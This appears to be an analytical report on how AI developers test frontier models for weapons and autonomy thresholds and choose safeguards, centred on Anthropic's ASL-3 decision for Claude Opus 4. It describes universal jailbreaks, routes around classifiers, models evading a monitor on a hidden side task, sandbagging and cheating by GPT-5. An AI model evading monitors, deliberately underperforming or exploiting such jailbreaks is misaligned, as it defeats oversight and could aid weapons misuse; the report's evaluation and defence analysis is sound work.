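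Anthropic also ran an exercise with the Frontier Design Group in which five PhD biologists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each was paired with someone skilled at using language models. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

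Mowshowitz quotes similar results for Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would be impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. These are opinions about what people could have done without the model, and testers need a comparison group to measure that.

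### Uplift trials

In a controlled uplift trial, researchers recruit people who fit the threshold's description, such as science graduates with no weapons training, and randomly divide them into two groups. Both groups get the same task, time limit and internet access, but only one gets the model. Graders who don't know who was in which group then score the work. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

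Suppose the group without the model scores 30% on average and the group with it scores 60%. The uplift is 30 percentage points, or a factor of two. The factor can mislead when scores are low. An increase from 2% to 6% triples the score, but people scoring 6% still have almost no usable plan.

The bigger problem is usually the small number of participants. With ten people in each group and individual scores that typically vary by about 20 points (the standard deviation), the 95% margin of error on the difference between the group averages is about 19 points. A measured uplift of 15 points would be consistent with anything from a drop of about 4 points to an uplift of 34. A small trial that finds no statistically significant uplift is therefore weak evidence that there isn't any.

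The result also depends on what the comparison group can use. If its members have only ordinary web search, the trial measures roughly how much the model helps in absolute terms. If they can use other companies' latest models, it measures how much this model adds beyond those models.

Most of these trials can only have people write plans, so they don't test the manual skill needed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of hands-on laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic now sometimes skips uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier.

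### Choices that change the answer

Testers must choose which snapshot of a model to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes tests on several snapshots of each model and on the final versions. Some snapshots did better at weapons-related tests and others at hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic gave its decision-makers the scores from all of them. Testing early leaves more time to act on the results, but the model may still change before release. METR recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, almost seven weeks before the model's release.

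Safety training also complicates testing, because a model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer. To avoid this, developers test a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot in most of the exercises with people. The snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspects that its judgement was also worse than the released model's. This matters because poor judgement was one of Anthropic's main reasons for concluding that the model had not reached the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the released model, but acknowledged that testing a different version modestly reduced its confidence.

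Elicitation can matter even more. One basic technique is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Another is best-of-N sampling, where testers collect several answers and keep the best. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, ten attempts will include at least one solution 89% of the time. A test that allows one attempt could therefore badly underestimate what a patient user who can recognise a correct answer would get.

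Changing a single setting can reverse a comparison between models. LinuxArena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings against an older monitor. The newer model therefore looks either better or worse than its predecessor at evading the monitor used at the time, depending on the setting.

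A model may also underperform if it detects that it is being tested. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks on OpenAI's GPT-5. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately, though the review also found many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI fill in a checklist, and the answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading.

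More time usually helps the model too. On the RNA task, Anthropic normally allowed two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In a second version, it gave the model eight earlier attempts with their scores, 24 hours and two million tokens. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. A malicious team could work for months, so it could probably get much more from the model than even the longer version shows.

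Finally, a developer must choose how often to test. If the pace of progress doubled, Anthropic's original sixfold safety margin would last only about five months, so a developer that tested twice a year could have models reach a threshold between tests. It therefore also needs to test whenever effective compute grows by a set amount.

### Anthropic's lapses in 2024

Anthropic broke some of its own testing rules in the first year of its policy. Anthropic found the problems when it reviewed its compliance in October 2024, and published them along with a new version of the policy:

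- It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others that it thought were better, without updating the policy. The policy was ambiguous about whether this was allowed.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as best-of-N sampling or chain-of-thought prompting.
- It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin.

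The three days are trivial, and Anthropic says it used them to improve elicitation. The last two problems are more serious because testers who haven't tried basic techniques and don't know how far the model is from danger can't be very confident that it is below the threshold. Anthropic had already recorded the elicitation gaps in an internal report, where it judged the risk of substantially underestimating its models to be low. It considered the danger from all four lapses minimal.

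Anthropic responded by tracking elicitation gaps systematically and extending the testing interval to six months. The longer interval is defensible because rushing makes tests worse, but it also means the company dealt with a missed deadline by relaxing it. Outsiders know about these lapses because Anthropic disclosed them, and would probably have struggled to discover any of them on their own.

### What a clean result proves

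Even a well-run test with a perfect result can't rule out dangerous behavior. If testers make 50 independent attempts to get a model to do something dangerous and it never does, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% per attempt, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from the chance of getting *n* clean attempts in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true rate is *p* per attempt. Setting that chance equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*.

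If people then used the model a million times in the same way, there could be up to 60,000 failures. Most chatbot use is nothing like a weapons test, but if one use in a thousand were, there could still be up to 60 failures, which is a lot if each one gives somebody serious help with a weapon. To lower the limit to one failure per million attempts, testers would need three million attempts without a failure.

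Attackers can also keep trying. At a success rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 300 attempts without a single success just to rule out a rate that high.

This assumes that the attempts resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. Fifty rewordings of the same request may provide little more information than one. If the grader misses half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles to 12%.

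Long tasks are expensive to run, so testers often make only a few attempts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight tries at the RNA task. A model that fails all eight tries at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 31% (the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for numbers this small). A developer can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold just by counting failures in a few attempts at long tasks. It also needs evidence that the model is far from succeeding, such as always getting stuck at an early step.

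### Why ruling out has become harder

That evidence was easier to get when models failed simple tests. A model that doesn't know basic virology can't guide anyone through making a virus. But Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. Passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

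The same thing happened with AI research. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but reported, as it had for Opus 4.5, that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling on most of the autonomy tests, and Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff members. This was a small sample, and the respondents' employer wanted to release the model.

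When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. Such a report makes the case that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. Anthropic had written a practice report on its models from the summer of 2025 and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis anyway, so writing one in advance made Anthropic less dependent on an uncertain judgement about the model's capabilities. This seems like a good response, although the report also relies on judgement.

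The rulings became even harder with later models. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not cross the automated-research threshold, but held this "with less confidence than for any prior model". In June, it ruled that Mythos 5 was below the novel-weapons threshold, but described this ruling as much less clear than for earlier models. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

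By September, Anthropic had stopped running its older automated tests of AI research ability because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. To assess Mythos 5.1, it relied most on its own experience using the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers. It also looked at the pace of progress, using an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Mythos 5.1 scored 162 on the index, with a 95% interval of 158 to 169, and Mythos 5 scored 159. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump and that progress had since continued at its earlier pace.

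METR read the same index differently two months later. It estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's threshold requires a factor of 2, so the index cannot show whether the company has crossed it.

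Anthropic's public estimate in August was just under 2, but the company was less certain in private than that suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the unpublished version of that month's Risk Report, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's November decision that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold.

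OpenAI ran into the same difficulty with hacking. A model reaches the Critical level of OpenAI's framework if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, after a few days of new internal results on its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI consulted expert assessments and concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It announced this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*.

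## Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4: deciding when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Anthropic had faced the same kind of uncertainty more than a year earlier, when preparing to release Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Its tests did not settle whether Opus 4 could help a novice make a biological weapon. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, which it had never used before, and Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ASL-2. Because the company published many of its scores and pass marks, outsiders can try to retrace the decision and see which parts depended on judgement.

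### The rules in force

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had taken effect eight days before the release. It had four thresholds (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear):

| Threshold | What the model could do | What crossing it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft |
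| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme | Probably ASL-4 safeguards against both |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned models were acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

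For CBRN-3, Anthropic considered attackers who had funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise. The baseline for comparison was 2023, as in the current policy. A model would cross CBRN-4 if it let a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists nearly match a world-class, state-backed weapons team. Anthropic set no threshold for hacking but promised to keep assessing the risk.

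The policy also required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, and if it couldn't, to act as though the model had crossed it. Showing this took a convincing account of the most likely threats, strong evidence from tests, elicitation that matched a realistic attacker's, and an informal forecast of how far scores might rise before the next round of testing. Anthropic expected there might be a long period in which it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule that threshold out. In that case it would apply ASL-3 and then check that the model didn't need ASL-4.

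Anthropic therefore relied mainly on tests meant to rule out a threshold. Proving that a model is dangerous is harder and usually takes a trial with human participants.

### The biological tests

CBRN-3 covers four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic ran its own tests only on biology. It relied on the British and American AI safety institutes for chemical risks and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological risks. To protect its secrets, the nuclear agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance.

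The most realistic biological test was an uplift trial. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten outside contractors up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had ordinary internet access, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated that Sonnet 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.70 and Opus 4 by 2.53. Every participant still made critical mistakes.

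Anthropic had decided that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a factor of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's factor was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to that limit to rule out the threshold.

Such caution makes sense for a trial this small. Anthropic reported the averages with figures of plus or minus 13 points for the control and Opus 4 groups, and 11 for the Sonnet 4 group. If these figures are standard deviations and each group had about nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's factor runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. Sonnet 4's runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, which doesn't. That would support treating the two models differently. But if the figures are 95% margins of error, Sonnet 4's interval reaches about 3.0, and the trial can't rule out a factor of 2.8 for either model.

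The upper mark may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, point out that five times the control group's 25% would be a score of 125%. Anthropic didn't say whether scores could exceed 100%. If they couldn't, the highest possible factor was 4.

Anthropic also asked Deloitte's biosecurity staff to spend three days trying to get the models' help with weapons development. The experts judged, without a numerical pass mark, whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased it at certain steps in developing a weapon, while Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to matter. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside red-teamers told Anthropic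 that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

In two long agent tasks, the model had to work through acquiring a pathogen from start to finish, including designing genetic sequences and laboratory protocols. Anthropic counted the best of five attempts. A score below 50% would help rule out the threshold, a score above 80% would help show that the model had crossed it, and a score in between called for more testing.

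These were the marks and results for the main automated and human tests:

| Test | Mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Reassuring below 0.50; alarming above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above |
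| Bioweapons knowledge | As good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions | 17 questions |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | One pathogen, with a workable design that gets past several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Laboratory biology questions (LAB-Bench) | Human level on all four sets | Three of four | Approaching human level on three |

Sonnet 4 scored above the lower mark on both virology tasks. Anthropic accurately described it as below the upper mark, but a company that has to rule out a threshold should care more about the lower mark.

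The knowledge tests did little to distinguish the models. Even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on the virology questions, so Anthropic considered that test saturated, meaning it was no longer useful for comparing models. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score any model had achieved was 43.8%. On the 33 bioweapons questions, both new models did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had matched or beaten experts on 18. Anthropic put little trust in this test because human grading made the scores unreliable.

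### AI research and hacking

Anthropic could rule out both AI research thresholds by showing that a model failed at something easier, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Both models fell short on a set of 42 hard bug fixes from real software projects, where the pass mark was half. Opus 4 solved 16.6 on average and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4. Both passed another task, writing an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file, where the pass mark was success in 20% of trials. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so Anthropic stopped using the task to rule anything out.

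Anthropic therefore had to rely more on harder tests. It ran the models on scaled-down versions of its own research projects, having committed in advance to rule out AI R&D-4 for any model that scored below 0.6. Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, both worse than Sonnet 3.7's 0.440. Anthropic suspected that this was partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model. Better prompts might have raised the scores, but Opus 4 was 0.245 short of the threshold. Four Anthropic researchers also each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own work, and none thought it could replace a junior colleague.

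To assess hacking, Anthropic looked mainly at attacks on computer networks, which are closest to real operations. Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges and Sonnet 4 solved one. No earlier Claude model had solved any without help. Anthropic also tested Opus 4 with specialised attack software on three larger simulated networks, but reported only that it generally did better than Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 4 wasn't tested on these networks. Anthropic concluded that neither model had catastrophically dangerous hacking abilities.

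Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, found the reasoning behind this conclusion very unclear. Sonnet 3.7 had already succeeded on two of the three larger networks, so a model that did better must have done very well. Anthropic also gave no pass mark.

Stein-Perlman also doubted Anthropic's elicitation. On some AI research tasks, an earlier model had scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests and 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable, but the gap between them is much larger than the 0.03 by which Sonnet 3.7 beat the earlier model in Anthropic's tests. The testers' method may therefore have affected the score more than the choice of model did.

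### Why the two models got different safeguards

Anthropic must have weighed the biology tests against one another, but it did not publish how much each one counted. No simple rule for combining the results produces its decision. If missing any one mark were enough to clear a model, Anthropic could have cleared both, because both missed the marks for bioweapons knowledge, DNA design and laboratory biology. A rule requiring ASL-3 for any model that reached a single mark would have applied to both, and also to Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, because all three beat the experts on the virology questions.

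Anthropic seems to have reasoned roughly as follows. It had judged Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below CBRN-3, but had warned that later models might soon reach it. Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 at the tasks closest to real weapons work. On Deloitte's updated grading, its uplift factor was 2.53, compared with 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7. Only Opus 4 had scored above an upper mark on a virology task, and the red-teamers were more worried about it. Anthropic could therefore no longer clear Opus 4 with the argument it had used for Sonnet 3.7. It considered that argument still valid for Sonnet 4, whose uplift factor of 1.70 was only a little higher than Sonnet 3.7's.

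Anthropic was still trying to determine whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold when it released the model. More testing might have settled the question, but determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model is to a threshold, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

The tests may have mattered less to the decision about Opus 4 than this suggests. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them, and to start learning how to improve them. Reassuring results would therefore probably not have kept Opus 4 at ASL-2. The results had more influence on whether Sonnet 4 also needed ASL-3 and whether Opus 4 needed something stricter.

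Anthropic called the decision precautionary. *Activating ASL3 protections*, its public announcement, explained that the company's policy allowed it to deploy a model under a higher standard even when it was not sure the model needed one. This makes the step sound more voluntary than it was, because the policy required ASL-3 once Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3. The voluntary part was preparing early enough that the requirement didn't delay the release.

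### Ruling out ASL-4

Acting as though Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3 meant that Anthropic also had to show that it was far below CBRN-4. For this it relied on three pieces of evidence:

- SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, wrote questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, Sonnet 3.7 had averaged 0.41 and Sonnet 4 averaged 0.37. The margins were 0.08 to 0.1, so the scores were about the same.
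- In six computing tasks related to analysing and designing pathogens, the models clearly fell short of the lower mark on four. On one of the others, half of the new models' outputs were above it. Anthropic found that models could do well on some of the tasks by looking up published answers, which made high scores less alarming.
- One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days testing the models. The expert found that Opus 4 gave some useful help in at least one place, but was about as capable overall as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safety training.

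The conclusion was probably right, because all three pieces of evidence suggest that Opus 4 was little better than Sonnet 3.7 at inventing new weapons, and Anthropic had judged Sonnet 3.7 to be a long way from CBRN-4. But one expert and two days is a small test, and the question set was weak evidence because SecureBio's staff expected human experts to score only about 10%, which models had already far exceeded. Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't know what a passing score would be and that its work on this kind of threat was still preliminary.

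The scores also depended on how Anthropic calculated them. When it took the best of 30 answers to each question, Opus 4's score rose from 0.45 to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average because attackers wouldn't know which answer was correct. That seems fair for a team that can't check its answers, but CBRN-4 is about state programmes, and one with a laboratory could test at least some of the answers.

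Comparing each model only with its predecessor also lets small improvements add up unnoticed, so Anthropic did not treat the result on SecureBio's questions as strong evidence. The same worry applies to Sonnet 4, for which Anthropic ruled out the CBRN-3 threshold partly because the model was only slightly better than Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic also had more at stake in this decision. It had built ASL-3 safeguards but hadn't yet published what ASL-4 would consist of, and critics have disputed whether this broke an earlier promise. If Anthropic had been unable to rule out CBRN-4, its rule would have required protections that it had not specified and presumably didn't have.

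### What the precaution achieved

A company that already has stricter safeguards has good reason to use them when it can't tell whether a model is dangerous. If Opus 4 was not dangerous, Anthropic would have unnecessarily spent more on computing and wrongly blocked some biology questions. If it was dangerous, the safeguards might have prevented a catastrophe. That made them worth using even if Anthropic thought the danger was unlikely. The company also got to test its classifiers and the security around the model's weights on a real product, when mistakes would probably do less harm than with a later model.

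The decision let people use Opus 4 without waiting for tests that might have taken months. Whether this was an advantage depends on how good the safeguards were. A model released under ASL-2 could be safe because it lacked the ability to do much harm, but the safety of Opus 4 might depend on safeguards that Anthropic expected to be imperfect at first.

Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It committed to keep evaluating the model, and said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model had not. A company has less reason to hurry such work once the safeguards are running. It could also find "we could not rule it out" easier to announce than "our model can help people build biological weapons". If the company leaves the question unresolved, the public will not learn whether the model has that capability.

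The approach also works only while the company has a stricter set of safeguards ready for models that might be dangerous. Otherwise, the same rule requires the company to find an equally effective stopgap or hold the model back.

### Whether an outsider could reach the same conclusion

The decision about Opus 4 is easy to support from the published evidence, because Anthropic needed only reasonable doubt that the model was below the threshold. Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. The tests largely didn't measure hands-on skill or the difficulty of getting access to a suitable laboratory. But they did make the danger plausible, so Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in using ASL-3.

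Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on skill matters. The experts it surveyed generally agreed it was important, but some thought people overstated it as a barrier. If those experts are right, a written plan is better evidence of danger than it seems, and Opus 4's results are more worrying.

Clearing Sonnet 4 required much more evidence, and the published case for clearing it is weak. Sonnet 4 was in the uncertain range on both virology tasks. Anthropic ran the uplift trial on an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released model. It planned further testing but didn't expect the results to change its decision. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous abilities. He also complained that Anthropic mostly didn't explain what its marks meant or which tests it was relying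 on, and he called the marks for the uplift trial and the bioweapons questions absurd.

When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it said it no longer considered LAB-Bench questions a valid way to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. For Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, according to Stein-Perlman, it reported only that the models scored below the cutoff and didn't mention its earlier view.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the system cards for Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a list of details that a reader needs to interpret a chemical or biological question set. For its best-reported test, Anthropic at least partly met 11 of the 23 applicable criteria. Google DeepMind did worse, with at most 5 of 19 for any test. None of the three companies gave an example question or said which results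 would have proved its conclusions wrong.

An example from the 33 bioweapons questions would have helped. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether the questions tested a model's memory for facts or its ability to reason and plan. A score of 17 means something different in each case. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed description of a bioweapons test could help somebody make a weapon. But Anthropic could have explained how it combined the results without revealing anything about pathogens.

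An outsider could therefore agree that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and was probably far from CBRN-4, but would have to take Anthropic's word that Sonnet 4 was safe under ASL-2. The Sonnet 4 decision needed public evidence the most, because it meant using fewer safeguards.

### OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT agent

Eight weeks later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and work with a user's files. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but would treat it as High anyway and switch on the safeguards that go with that rating.

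ChatGPT agent's test results were hardly different from those of OpenAI's earlier models. It did no better than they had on 350 virology questions, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, it did better than any previous OpenAI model but still fell short of the median expert's 42%. It correctly answered four of ten very difficult questions from SecureBio that depended on searching the scientific literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside experts found it very good at explaining biology, but thought its errors could make someone with a little experience lose months of work.

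Flat scores can hide progress if a test is too easy. OpenAI earlier found that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of SecureBio's virology test. Reed and colleagues note that when SecureBio used a harder format, in which a model must select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

OpenAI argued from an accumulation of small improvements, whereas Anthropic had pointed to a large jump in ability. OpenAI's previous models had already been close to the High threshold, so later improvements that might each look minor could together push a model over it. This reasoning deals well with the problem of comparing each model only with the last. It would also have counted against clearing Sonnet 4, whose improvement over Sonnet 3.7 was small but followed earlier signs of uplift.

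If small steps add up, one of OpenAI's earlier models may have crossed the threshold before July. Stein-Perlman, in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, thought the High rating was reasonable but didn't think OpenAI had ruled out the same danger for o3, which it had released in April. o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 gave novices no meaningful help. He also noted that OpenAI was relying on its safeguards for the first time to argue that a system was safe.

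The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, was more enthusiastic, and praised the rating in *Risky Business* as a best practice that other developers could follow. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without comprehensive protections. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card later gave the main reasoning model the same precautionary rating, in almost the same words.

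### Anthropic's later models

ASL-3 soon became Anthropic's normal starting point for its strongest models. By August 2025, when the company updated Opus 4, the practical question was whether a model needed more than ASL-3. The biology section of the *Claude 4.1 System Card* deals first with ruling out ASL-4, then covers the automated tests for ASL-3 as additional evaluations.

Anthropic also changed its marks. In 2025, a model reached the mark on the DNA screening test if it succeeded with one pathogen. By September 2026 it had to succeed with all ten, so Mythos 5.1, which succeeded with one, fell short. The scoring had also changed, so Mythos 5.1 might not have met the old mark either, but a result that would once have looked close to alarming now looked like a clear failure. A company may have good reason to raise a mark, for example if the old one turned out to be too easy, but if it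 does so as its models improve, it should explain why.

The approach became harder to sustain as models approached thresholds above CBRN-3. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 in early 2026, but thought the company's process for such decisions was breaking down and might lead to the wrong decision on Opus 5.

Anthropic changed the process that February. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model as the first Anthropic assessed under the new policy, which puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6 and had reached the ceiling on many tests. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was still low, but acknowledged that this conclusion involved judgement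 calls.

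## Choosing safeguards and showing that they are enough

A developer that treats a model as dangerous has to guard against both customers who try to get harmful help through the ordinary product and thieves who copy the weights and run the model without any protections. Blocking only one of these routes achieves little, because attackers can switch to the other.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. ASL-3 has two parts. The deployment standard requires measures that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. The security standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal the model's weights.

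### Protection against misuse

Training a model to refuse is a weak barrier on its own. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its refusals, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject. In 2025, anyone could easily find universal jailbreaks for most models. Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because the experts it consulted thought a novice would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. It did not aim to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts.

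The main barrier is a set of classifiers that screen both prompts and answers. To build them, Anthropic wrote a list of rules, which it calls a constitution, that sorts uses into prohibited, possibly legitimate but relevant to weapons, and clearly fine. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), which introduced the method, explains that the output classifier checks an answer while the model is still writing it, and the input classifier catches attempts to get around the output classifier. Anthropic can change what it blocks by editing the rules and generating new examples. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, one of the four kinds of weapon in the CBRN-3 threshold.

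Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to get through, so it added ways to find and fix them:

- Slower, more powerful classifiers look through past conversations. They can't stop an answer, but they can reveal a jailbreak that the live classifiers missed.
- A bug bounty pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. At about 50 hours of skilled work for a good one, the top reward comes to $520 an hour.
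- Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials.
- When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it has a language model write many variations on it and retrains the classifiers on those.

Anthropic tested the last of these on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks. It trained a classifier on variations of the older half, which reduced the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though putting it into the product could take days. The newer attacks came from the same exercise as the older ones, so they may have been unusually similar. Anthropic expects that a fundamentally new kind of attack could take weeks or months to fix.

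### Protection against theft

Anthropic's security standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted attacks by states. It leaves out the people best placed to steal the model: state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic widened the insider exclusion eight days before the release.

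The company introduced more than 100 new controls. Employees who need the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access is temporary. Company computers run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code need extra review. About 5.2% of staff worked on security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% range expected under the standard.

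A less common control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are large, this slows theft and gives the security team more time to notice it. If a model's weights took up a terabyte, a thief could send them out in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need more than 11 days at a megabyte per second. Anthropic described its first version as preliminary and hoped eventually to set the limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

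### Arguing that the safeguards suffice

To show that a model is safe to release, a developer has to explain how its safeguards prevent a particular harm, not just list them. This means stating the harm, listing the ways someone could cause it, giving evidence that something blocks each one, and estimating the risk that remains.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes such an argument. The harm is the one in the CBRN-3 threshold, a novice getting significant help with a weapon. Anthropic considered seven routes:

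| Route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Using a publicly known universal jailbreak | Classifiers make such jailbreaks rare, and Anthropic expects to find and fix them quickly |
| Finding a new universal jailbreak | The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and other researchers do |
| Buying a secret one | The seller would have to keep it from Anthropic, and the buyer would risk detection |
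| Abusing a trusted user's exemption | Vetting, monitoring and security requirements for those users |
| Stealing the weights | The security controls |
| Using a copy that someone else stole and shared | The security controls, and Anthropic's efforts to shut the copy down |
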